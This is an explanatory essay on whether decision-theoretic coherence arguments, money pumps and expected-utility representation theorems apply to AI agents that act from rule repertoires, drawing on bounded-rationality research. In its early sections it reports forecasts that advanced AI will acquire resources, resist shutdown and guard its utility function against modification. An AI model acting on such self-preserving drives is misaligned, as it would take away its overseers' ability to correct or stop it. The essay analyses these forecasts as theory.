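# Do coherence arguments for utility maximisation apply to AI agents that act from context-triggered rules?

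## What are coherence arguments, and what is an agent that acts from rules?

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result. Their shared conclusion is that an agent will lose things it values, and get nothing in return, unless it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Writers on AI safety have used this conclusion to predict that capable AI systems will come to choose this way, because they will avoid such losses. Several well-known forecasts about advanced AI, such as that it will gather resources or resist shutdown, start from this prediction.

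Many agents don't work like this internally. A driver brakes when the light turns red without weighing up the possible outcomes. Some theories of bounded rationality (the study of good choice with limited time and computing power) and some accounts of trained neural networks describe agents that act entirely from many ready-made rules, with the situation determining which rule they follow. Whether coherence arguments apply to such agents depends on what the underlying theorems assume.

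### Expected utility

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weight each payoff by its chance and add them up: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from this bet and then swaps out two of its ingredients. Utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, takes the place of money. Credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, take the place of objective chances, which an agent seldom knows. The expected utility of an act a is then

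EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in s, and sₐ is what happens if the agent does a in that state.

The swap can change whether the agent should take a bet. Suppose the £4 is the agent's bus fare home, so that losing it has a utility of −8, while winning £10 has a utility of only +5. The expected utility of the bet is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.5, so the agent does better to refuse.

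### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for a utility function of this kind to exist. The things their agent compares are prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the 20% chance of staying dry and 80% chance of getting wet that come with leaving an umbrella at home. Write A ≻ B when the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B when it either prefers A or is indifferent. Write pA + (1−p)C for the prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are:

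- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. The agent will give up the middling B for a gamble on A against C if A is likely enough, and will keep B if C is likely enough.
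- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both options, at the same odds, leaves their ranking alone.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as much expected utility as B. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem.

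A small example shows where the utilities come from. Suppose coffee is the agent's best outcome, with utility 1, water is its worst, with utility 0, and tea is in between. The axioms guarantee that, for some probability of coffee, the agent is indifferent between tea for certain and a gamble that gives coffee with that probability and water otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, tea has utility 0.7. Now suppose the agent is offered a coin flip between tea and water. By independence, replacing the tea with the gamble doesn't change how the agent rates the flip, which becomes a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of coffee and otherwise water. The flip's expected utility is also 0.35. Every prospect can be reduced in this way to some chance of coffee and otherwise water, and the agent picks the prospect with the highest chance of coffee.

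So the utilities in the theorem describe which gambles the agent would accept. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay that disputes the fourth axiom, independence, warns against reading them as amounts of satisfaction, because they also depend on the agent's attitude to risk. The essay also says that independence is the axiom that forces preferences to be linear in probabilities. An agent that violates it can still rank every prospect, but not by a probability-weighted average of utilities.

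People readily violate independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first one preceded by a coin flip, with nothing won on tails, so no utility function produces both preferences.

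Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes two kinds of result. The first shows that choices satisfying certain conditions can be represented by a mathematical structure. The second shows that agents who violate such conditions follow dominated strategies, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is of the first kind, so it doesn't show that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off. Showing that takes a further argument, usually a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

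Suppose an agent holds A, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It then holds A again but has lost three pence, and it will make the same trades again.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) builds far more careful money pumps than this, for agents that know the whole series of offers in advance. He argues that these pumps work against agents whose preferences violate completeness, transitivity or independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

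### From the axioms to a prediction about AI

Gustafsson's question is what rationality requires. The AI argument needs a forecast of how machines will behave, and Bales sets it out in three premises:

1. Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
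3. Informativeness: knowing that advanced AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps people to make useful predictions about what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and so, by the representation theorem, behave as a maximiser. This conclusion doesn't depend on informativeness, which Bales adds because a model of AI that predicts nothing is of little use.

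The argument for avoidance is that several pressures make AI systems more competent. Developers work to improve them, the market selects for competent ones, and AI increasingly helps to improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should eliminate exploitability.

Bales rejects all three premises as they stand. He argues that the exploitability premise fails because there is no true money pump for continuity. Against the avoidance premise, he argues that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. Against the informativeness premise, he argues that any behaviour can count as maximising something. He still accepts a weaker claim, that the pressure on AI systems will push them towards approximating a maximiser, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim is easier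 to believe than the original, but it is much harder to derive predictions from.

### Where the argument came from

The AI version of the argument goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that improves itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) found it unconvincing to simply cite the axioms, because that doesn't explain why a system that developed in some complicated way should obey them. He thought it more convincing to show that violating them wastes resources. So he recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of using up space, time, matter or free energy with no benefit by the agent's own standards. His example was a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore drives in circles. He said that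 an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

Omohundro also held that a system's starting design hardly matters. Neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers would all converge, because a system able to rewrite itself would look for its vulnerabilities in advance and remove them. This claim is central to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007). *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in February 2008) added the consequences that made the argument famous: almost any such system would protect its utility function from modification, protect itself from harm and try to acquire resources.

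Omohundro's mechanism needs an agent that inspects and repairs itself. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, loosened that requirement in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), which argues that any strong and general optimisation is enough to make an agent appear coherent. If an AI spends $150 on taxi rides that end where they began, its programmers may object, reinforcement learning may favour less wasteful behaviour, or the AI may notice that the money has gone.

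Yudkowsky's conclusion is also more guarded than Omohundro's. Perfect coherence would take too much computation, so he predicts only that humans will be unable to name in advance any large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent. If an incoherence is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent has enough computing power to remove it. He makes an exception for incoherence that does the agent no harm, because the agent would gain nothing by using even a little computing power to fix it. An agent that acts from rules might have a lot of this harmless incoherence.

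The 2017 essay made the case using dominated strategies and presented it as the shared lesson of a large family of theorems. Its own demonstrations are less rigorous than that suggests, and Yudkowsky calls them in a footnote intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

### Computing expected utility, or only behaving as if

Saying that an agent "maximises expected utility" can be a claim about how it makes decisions or only about how it behaves. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes an agent that lists its possible actions, computes the expected utility of each, takes the highest, and then updates its beliefs based on what happens. The theorem he then cites concerns only agents that behave "as if" they did this. Bales adopts this weaker reading, arguing that an agent's inner workings make no difference to someone who wants to predict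 its behaviour.

Yudkowsky illustrates the weaker reading with a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option over $600,000, and meets none in between. His decisions are equally consistent with valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may never have put a figure on a life, and may find the idea repugnant.

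On this reading, an agent isn't exempt from coherence arguments just because it is made of rules. In the same Stanford talk, Omohundro points out that a program can save time by storing answers instead of recomputing them, and that in the extreme case the whole program becomes a lookup table. A table that listed the utility-maximising chess move for every position would consist only of rules, but it would play exactly like a program that calculated each move. Evidence about how an agent works internally is much more relevant to Omohundro's stronger forecast that sufficiently advanced systems will want to represent their preferences with an explicit utility function.

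### What a rule repertoire is

A rule repertoire is a stock of ready-made rules, each with a trigger (the situation that calls it up) and a response. When several triggers are present at once, something has to decide which rule acts, and that something is the arbitration. A warehouse robot might run on three rules:

- If a person is within two metres, stop.
- If the battery is below 20%, drive to the charger.
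- If a parcel is waiting, carry it to its shelf.

Arbitration could follow a fixed order of priority, from the top of the list down. If a parcel is waiting, the battery is at 15% and a person is standing close by, all three rules are triggered and the robot stops. If the battery rule were at the top instead, the same rules would make the robot drive off past the person. Arbitration is therefore as much a part of the agent as the rules are. It could also favour the rule whose trigger best fits the situation, or the one that has worked recently.

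Omohundro's Summit talk includes a real example of an animal that can be described as acting from a rule. A male bird mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's family car for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. Omohundro called this a vulnerability in the bird's preference system. One could equally say that the bird had a rule, "if a rival is in the territory, attack", and that the bumper triggered it. If the bird wants the rival gone, it is failing badly, and a cleverer bird would change its behaviour. But a bird that merely has the rule is doing what served its ancestors well in places without bumpers. Omohundro partly grants this, since he says that evolution removes irrationality only in the situations that actually occur.

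### A choice, a policy and a preference

At nine o'clock the robot's battery is at 15%, nobody is near, and a parcel is waiting. The robot drives to the charger. In this single choice, it takes one option from a menu, the set of options available at the time. The robot's policy, by contrast, specifies what it does in every situation it could observe. The three rules and their order of priority determine most of this policy, but they don't cover the case where no trigger is present.

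A preference, by contrast, is a standing comparison between two options. Bales reads it as a disposition to choose one option over the other if offered both. The robot's choice at nine o'clock suggests that it prefers charging to carrying parcels. But at noon, with the same two options and the battery at 80%, it carries the parcel. An observer can make these choices consistent by treating "charging when low" and "charging when nearly full" as different outcomes with different utilities, though an observer who is free to split outcomes at will can make any behaviour look consistent.

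Omohundro overlooks this distinction when he defends completeness, the theorem's requirement that the agent can compare all possible outcomes. He finds it reasonable because the agent may have to choose between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!" But a robot with no rule for some pair of options will still do something, perhaps take whichever is nearer, and that is poor evidence that it ranks one above the other.

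The difference between preferences and responses to triggers matters most when sensible rules together produce circular choices. Gustafsson's book opens with a job candidate who has three offers: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate's preferences run in a circle, which two rules can reproduce: choose the grander title when the salaries are close, and the higher salary when they are far apart. These rules pick full over associate, associate over assistant, and assistant over full. If these picks are preferences, the candidate is open to a money pump, but if each is only a rule's response to its trigger, we don't yet know what the candidate would do when someone starts charging for swaps.

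AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, holds that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their choices might thwart, so some possible entities face no pressure towards coherence. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* goes further, voicing the suspicion that powerful systems in the real world are a different type of thing from utility maximisers. Yudkowsky's 2015 argument offers a reply to both, which is that programmers who lose $150 on taxi fares will want the behaviour gone, whatever type of thing produced it. But that reply relies on the programmers' preferences, whereas the theorem concerns the agent's own. The theorem assumes an agent that already has preferences over every prospect, while a set of rules supplies only responses to situations. To apply the theorem to an agent that acts from rules,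 an observer would need a justification for inferring preferences from those responses.

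## Why might choosing among ready-made rules be rational?

A long-standing minority in economics and psychology argues that an agent with limited knowledge and computing power often does better by following rules than by trying to maximise expected utility. If they are right, rules may survive competitive pressure even among capable agents, so it matters how an observer should interpret them. Some in this minority favour rules to save effort, some to avoid mistakes, and some because they think expected utility is not a valid standard of rationality outside artificial problems. Only the last claim directly challenges the coherence arguments.

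### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that an agent following the standard theory needs a definite pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those pay-offs and usually a probability for each outcome. He saw no evidence that people make such computations in complicated situations, or that they could. His alternative, which he later called satisficing, is to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first option found whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

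Suppose someone selling a house will take anything over $15,000. If offers come one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, a threshold is a sensible way to choose. Some might object that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon replied that the two offers may never be available at the same time.

In an appendix, Simon derives the best threshold for a seller who knows the odds of every future offer. It equals the price the seller can expect to get after refusing the current offer. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept whatever comes on day three. The seller can expect $15,000 on day three, so should refuse anything lower on day two. The expected price from day two onward is therefore (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000, which is the best threshold for day one.

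A seller who doesn't know how likely different offers are can't calculate the best minimum price to accept. Simon's seller instead starts with a high minimum, adjusts it as offers come in, and sells when an offer exceeds it. A seller who could calculate the minimum would also take the first offer above it, so an observer who saw only the sale couldn't tell whether the seller had calculated it.

Looking for a good enough option can take far less search than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best one, he cut the number of sequences he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions.

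Satisficing also works without a complete ranking. Simon's example is a person comparing two jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no common scale for the four. The person can set a minimum for each and accept the first job that meets them all. If the second job would also have met them, accepting the first is not evidence that the person prefers it.

Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann developed this idea in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) presents it as a general model of behaviour that doesn't optimise. The decision maker has several goals, each with a scale of discrete steps, and doesn't know in advance which combinations are achievable. In a lecture, Selten added an "urgency order" among the goals. For example, a firm might be at step 3 on profit and step 2 on market share, with market share the more urgent. It first tries to reach step 3 on market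 share. If that proves impossible without giving up profit, it tries for step 4 on profit, and if that fails too, it stays where it is.

The firm never decides how much profit a gain in market share is worth. It might also have stopped at a different combination of the two if it had started somewhere else. An observer who inferred a rate of exchange between the two goals from the firm's final position would be attributing to it a rate it never used.

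### Why uncertainty can favour fewer rules

Simon's agents use rules because calculation is expensive. Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), offered a different reason: an agent that can't reliably tell which situation it is in may do better without some of its options. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the condition for including an action in a repertoire using five quantities:

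- π is the probability that the situation is right for the action.
- r is the probability that the agent takes the action when the situation is right.
- w is the probability that the agent takes it when the situation is wrong.
- g is the gain from taking it at the right time.
- ℓ is the loss from taking it at the wrong time.

The action is worth including if πrg − (1 − π)wℓ > 0, which rearranges to

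r/w > ((1 − π)/π) × (ℓ/g)

The left side measures how reliably the agent uses the action. The right side is the minimum reliability that makes the action worth having, and it rises as suitable occasions for the action become rarer.

The warehouse robot could have a fourth rule: if a parcel is leaking, take it to quarantine. Suppose one parcel in 100 leaks, the robot spots 90% of leaks, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound parcels. Isolating a leak saves £100, while quarantining a sound parcel costs £10. The rule gains £0.90 per parcel (0.01 × 0.9 × £100) and loses about £0.50 (0.99 × 0.05 × £10), so the robot should have it. If false alarms rise to 10%, the loss is £0.99 and the robot is better off without the rule, even though quarantine is the right response to every real leak.

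Heiner concluded that uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable, because fewer actions pass the test as reliability falls. Langlois thought this explanation incomplete, since an agent in an unchanging environment also behaves rigidly. He imagined a game in which the environment makes one of three moves. The agent earns 3 for matching the move and 0 for a mismatch, but it can always earn 2 with a fourth, all-purpose action. If the environment always makes the same move, the agent should always match it. If the environment varies and the agent can track the changes, it should vary its moves. Once its chance of matching falls below two in three, it expects less than 2 from trying and should always take the all-purpose action. Behaviour is therefore rigid in both unchanging and very unpredictable environments, but very unpredictable ones favour general-purpose rules over specialised ones.

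Heiner's condition compares expected gains once for a whole rule, instead of each time the agent acts. It is therefore no reason to abandon expected utility, and it fits well with the proposal that agents should use expected utility to choose their rules.

### Take-the-best

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, together with Selten and others, describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox", a repertoire of rules that each suit some environments and fail in others. They judge a rule by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it works in the environment where it is used, rather than by its internal consistency. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) traces this approach to Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

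The most studied tool is take-the-best, a rule for inferring which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose a person has to say which of two invented cities, Arden and Brock, has more inhabitants. They know whether each city has each of four features, which serve as cues to its population. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature has more inhabitants, among pairs where only one city has it.

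| Cue | Validity | Arden | Brock |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 0.95 | no | no |
| International airport | 0.85 | yes | no |
| University | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Top-division football team | 0.70 | no | yes |

1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, from the most valid down. Neither city is a capital, so the person moves on to the airport.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that separates the cities. Only Arden has an airport, so the person never looks at the other two cues.
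3. Decision: infer that the city with the feature is larger. The answer is Arden.

Another rule, the weighted additive strategy, uses all the features. It adds up the validities of the features that each city has, giving 0.85 for Arden and 0.75 + 0.70 = 1.45 for Brock, so its answer is Brock.

Which rule does better depends on the environment. Suppose the true weights of the four cues were 8, 4, 2 and 1. Arden would then score 4 and Brock 3, which agrees with take-the-best. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so later cues cannot outweigh the first cue that separates the cities. Gigerenzer reports the general result, which Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage published in 1999, that no linear model can predict better than take-the-best if the weights decrease exponentially.

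With the same weights, each column of answers can be read as a binary number. If yes is 1 and no is 0, Arden's column is 0100, or four, and Brock's is 0011, or three. Take-the-best always picks the option with the larger number, so its choices can't run in a circle as the job candidate's did, provided the order of the cues is fixed and the person knows every fact. An agent can therefore act from rules and still satisfy transitivity. Inconsistency becomes more likely when the situation can change which rule the agent uses.

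### How a rule gets selected

What a person remembers partly determines which rules they can use. Someone who has heard of only one of the two cities can't compare them cue by cue, but can guess that the one they recognise is larger. Someone who has heard of both can't use recognition to choose between them, and needs a rule like take-the-best.

When several rules remain available, the agent could compare their costs and benefits. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out a difficulty with this. The agent would need a strategy for making the comparison, and then a way of selecting that strategy, which threatens an infinite regress. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, had proposed that people learn from experience which rule pays. In their model, each rule i has an expectancy q(i), and the person uses it with probability

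p(i) = q(i) / Σ q(j)

where the sum runs over all the rules the person has. Whatever a rule earns is added to its expectancy, so successful rules come up more often.

Rieskamp applied the model to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), in which 24 people each made 180 choices between company shares. Each correct choice earned 7 pence. Participants could buy up to six pieces of information per choice at a penny each. Buying all six left a profit of at most a penny, while guessing at random earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who compared costs and benefits at the outset would have picked a rule that needs little information.

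Rieskamp estimated that participants began, on average, with a 59% preference for the weighted additive strategy and a 41% preference for take-the-best, although ten of the 24 favoured take-the-best from the start. He estimated the initial expectancies at about 74 for weighted additive and 52 for take-the-best. If each success adds 7, ten successes with take-the-best raise its expectancy to 122 and its probability of use to 62%. In the last third of the experiment, the original researchers classified 11 people as using take-the-best and nine as weighing the evidence more broadly.

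This is reasonable evidence that people arrive at a rule by learning, though it doesn't prove that they have separate rules in their heads. Rieskamp acknowledges that nobody can observe the strategies directly and that a model without any might explain the choices better. People also often adapt faster than they would if they learned from pay-offs alone, which would produce rather fixed habits. They may learn to use features of a problem to predict how accurate and how quick each rule will be.

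Choosing among rules in this way can itself produce inconsistency. A person halfway through learning will sometimes answer Arden and sometimes Brock on the same facts, depending on which rule comes up. But the rules themselves may be very good. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes an automated search for strategies that make the best use of limited computing resources. The search rediscovered both take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy.

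### Small worlds and large ones

Gigerenzer rejects the view that expected utility is the correct standard and rules are an easier way of approximating it. He cites one of the theory's founders, the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended the representation theorem to agents who supply their own probabilities. Savage thought the theory was binding only in a "small world", where the agent can list in advance every possible state of the world and every consequence of its actions. He called it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen.

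Roulette is a small world, and so is a slot machine with an unknown bias, because the player knows what could come up. Launching a new product is not a small world, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Gigerenzer argues that an agent in such cases can't meaningfully assign subjective probabilities, since it doesn't know what to distribute them over. He adds that even when a problem is fully specified, it can also be too big to solve. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 61 towns has more possible routes than there are atoms in the universe.

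The economist Ken Binmore also argues that expected utility theory applies only in small worlds. He says that an agent can make its judgements consistent only by working out in advance how it would respond to every possible piece of evidence, and that a large world has too many surprises for an agent to do this.

The economist Milton Friedman, by contrast, thought it legitimate to treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, provided that the resulting theory predicted well. But the theory has predicted people's behaviour badly. Gigerenzer cites a 2014 review of 50 years of evidence, which rated the power of utility functions to predict fresh data as "poor-to-nonexistent". This should worry anyone who makes the same "as if" argument about AI, although machines might fit the theory better than people do.

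Savage's restriction weakens some parts of the coherence argument much more than others. The theorem assumes that an agent has preferences over every prospect. An agent that can't list the outcomes doesn't have all these preferences, so it is doubtful that one utility function would describe everything it does. But a money pump requires far fewer preferences, and the job candidate can lose money on just three offers, however many unforeseeable things might happen elsewhere.

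In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications, which are small worlds where concerns about alignment may be less urgent. But AI agents already write software and use the web, where nobody can list all the outcomes beforehand. If rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility there, that removes one reason to expect such agents to behave like maximisers, but it gives us no reason to think they are safe.

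### When simple rules beat optimisation

The best-known evidence for simple rules in a large world comes from investing. Standard portfolio theory computes the best balance between average return and risk. To use it on 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, whereas dividing the money equally requires no estimates.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. None of the models did consistently better than equal division on returns outside the data used for estimation. For US shares, they calculated that the models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

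Gigerenzer explains results like this by the trade-off between bias and variance, which he set out with Henry Brighton in 2009. Bias is how far a method is off on average, and variance is how much its answers scatter from one sample of data to the next. Random noise aside,

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an investor divides money between two funds, and the ideal share for the first is 60%. Equal division is always 10 points out, so its squared error is 100. An optimiser's estimates average 60%, but with little data they might have a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a mean squared error of 400. Matching equal division would mean halving that standard deviation, which takes about four times as much data. The simple rule does better only when its bias is small. If the ideal share were 90%, equal division would have a squared error of 1,600, well above the optimiser's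 400.

Gigerenzer also reports that he and his colleagues found data sets on which take-the-best and other simple rules predicted at least as accurately as random forests and support vector machines, two standard machine-learning methods. This doesn't show that such data sets are common, and he describes himself as a contestant in this debate, not an observer.

Defenders of expected utility reply that the optimiser did worse because it treated uncertain estimates as exact. DeMiguel and colleagues also attribute its poor performance to estimation error. An agent that maximised expected utility would allow for its uncertainty. In the example, it could put 20% of the weight on the optimiser's answer and 80% on equal division. Its squared error would then be 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 = 80, lower than that of either method alone. But to choose these weights, the investor needs some idea of how large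 each method's error is likely to be.

Later tests support this reply. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, traced the optimisers' poor record to estimating expected returns from short samples of recent data. With longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, combined equal division with optimising models and found that the mixtures beat equal division in most cases. So the portfolio evidence shows that optimising on bad estimates is a mistake, but it doesn't show that expected utility is the wrong standard.

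The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a broader version of the reply. It argues that the theory of utility maximisation doesn't specify how an agent should arrive at the best act, so habits and heuristics may be efficient ways to find it. The theory even predicts that agents will use them.

One of the book's own examples shows the weakness of this defence. Someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, and you have ten seconds. The best act is to say "181 and 457". This answer follows from arithmetic you already believe, so an ideal agent would be certain of it, but knowing that doesn't help you find it. Under this defence, expected utility remains a standard for judging choices, but an agent with limited computing power needs another source for its rules.

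The success of equal division doesn't show that incoherence is an advantage either. A risk-averse investor who had no reason to expect anything different from one fund than from another would maximise expected utility by dividing the money equally. The conflict with coherence appears only when the set of funds on offer changes. An investor who always divides equally puts 50% into shares when offered one bond fund and one share fund. If the provider splits the share fund into three identical ones, the same rule puts 75% into shares, even though the investor's opinion of bonds and shares hasn't changed and the same investments are available.

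## Can any set of rules be redescribed as maximising utility?

Yes, if the observer can describe outcomes in as much detail as they like. Take the warehouse robot and its three rules. Let h be everything the robot has observed and done so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Define

u(h, a) = 1 if the rules produce a after h, and 0 otherwise

A utility function can score a robot's choices by giving 1 to the action its rules prescribe and 0 to any other. With nobody near and the battery at 15%, driving to the charger scores 1 and carrying a parcel scores 0. At 80%, the scores are the other way round. Over 100 choices, a robot that follows its rules scores 100, and any other behaviour scores less. The robot therefore maximises utility, whatever its rules are. If an engineer changed the order of the rules, the robot would still maximise utility, but the utility function would be different.

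Bales applies the same idea to an agent that seems to violate transitivity. A trader starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays another to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The preferences behind these trades appear to run in a circle. But suppose the trader's utilities depend on the date:

- At time 1, a banana is worth more than an apple.
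- At time 2, a carrot is worth more than a banana.
- At time 3, an apple is worth more than a carrot.

"A banana at time 1" and "a banana at time 2" are now different outcomes. No outcome appears in more than one comparison, so the trader's preferences don't form a circle, and it has paid a penny each time for something it wanted.

Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that whole history above every other, as AI Impacts explains, crediting Rohin Shah. Shah made this point about AI in 2018, and Richard Ngo developed it in 2019. Coherence therefore doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a machine that waves its arm in time with the digits of pi maximises a utility function that rates this behaviour highest.

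### What the redescription costs

When outcomes are described this finely, the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour. It also doesn't predict any, because an observer has to know what the rules do before writing down the utility function. The trader's dated utilities fit its first three trades but don't predict what it will do at time 4.

This is why Bales rejects the informativeness premise, the claim that knowing an AI behaves like a maximiser helps people predict it. He adds that restricting the utilities is not enough if the observer can still assign the agent any probabilities. For example, someone who goes out in a storm without an umbrella may hate getting wet but be certain the rain will miss them.

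Consistent beliefs can be as wild as consistent utilities. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2015), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does. These add up to 100%, so the beliefs are coherent. A similar belief held by the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

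### Confining utility to outcomes or resources

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that nobody meant utility functions like these. If an outcome consists only of the fruit the trader holds and the money it has left, the trader has simply lost three pence, because it ends up with the apple it started with. Omohundro's "vulnerabilities" work in the same way, because he counts only the resources an agent uses up.

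The theorem then has content again, but only because outcomes have been restricted to snapshots of the world at one moment. That restriction is not part of the theorem, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof works for any set of outcomes, including complete histories. Snapshots also leave out some sensible goals. Someone who wants to walk an entire coastal path is not satisfied by taking a taxi to the end, although they would finish in the same place.

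Anyone who uses the theorem to predict what AI will do therefore has to justify the restriction. Bales says it must plausibly describe the AI systems in question. To support a restriction, he suggests studying current systems, on the assumption that future ones will descend from them, or arguing that advanced AI will probably have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because these take less computing power. He considers the need for such evidence a serious drawback, since the original argument was attractive largely because it seemed to need so few assumptions.

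In some cases the restriction is easy to justify. In Yudkowsky's example, the programmers count the wasted taxi fares in dollars and will train or replace the AI accordingly, so the people who control the agent supply the restriction. The triviality objection only removes a supposed proof that AI will avoid going in wasteful circles, and gives no reason to expect that it will go in them.

### When a finer description is justified

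Labelling the fruit by date looks like cheating because its only purpose is to save the theory. But biologists have found cases where a finer description helps explain behaviour. In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that an animal choosing among three feeding patches can maximise its fitness and still appear to have circular preferences, because a patch it doesn't choose today may be available as a fallback tomorrow.

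A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal must eat once within two days or it will starve. After eating, it can stay safely in its den. Each day it visits one patch, and the richer patches are more dangerous.

| Patch | Chance of being killed | Chance of food, if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 100% |

Suppose the animal has access to only two of the patches, and the same two on both days. If it hasn't eaten by day two, its best option is always the richer patch. That gives it a 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5% chance of surviving with B, or 80% with C. Its chance of surviving both days depends on where it goes first:

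- With A and B, starting at A gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 54%. Starting at B gives 0.425 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.425 ≈ 61%. It should choose B.
- With B and C, starting at B gives 0.425 + 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 76.5%. Starting at C gives 80%. It should choose C.
- With A and C, starting at A gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%. Starting at C gives 80%. It should choose A.

On the first day, the animal picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices form a cycle because patch A is worth more when C is available the next day. With C as a fallback, the animal can try the safe patch, A, first, but if its only fallback is B, it needs two attempts at B.

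If the description of each option includes the next day's patches, the preferences no longer form a circle. "A today, with C tomorrow if needed" gives an 84% chance of survival and "A today, with B tomorrow if needed" gives 54%, so they are different prospects. One utility function, 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, ranks all such prospects. It also makes a testable prediction. If all three patches will be open on day two, whichever two are open today, the animal should rank A first (84%), C second (80%) and B last (76.5%). The trader's dated utilities make no such prediction.

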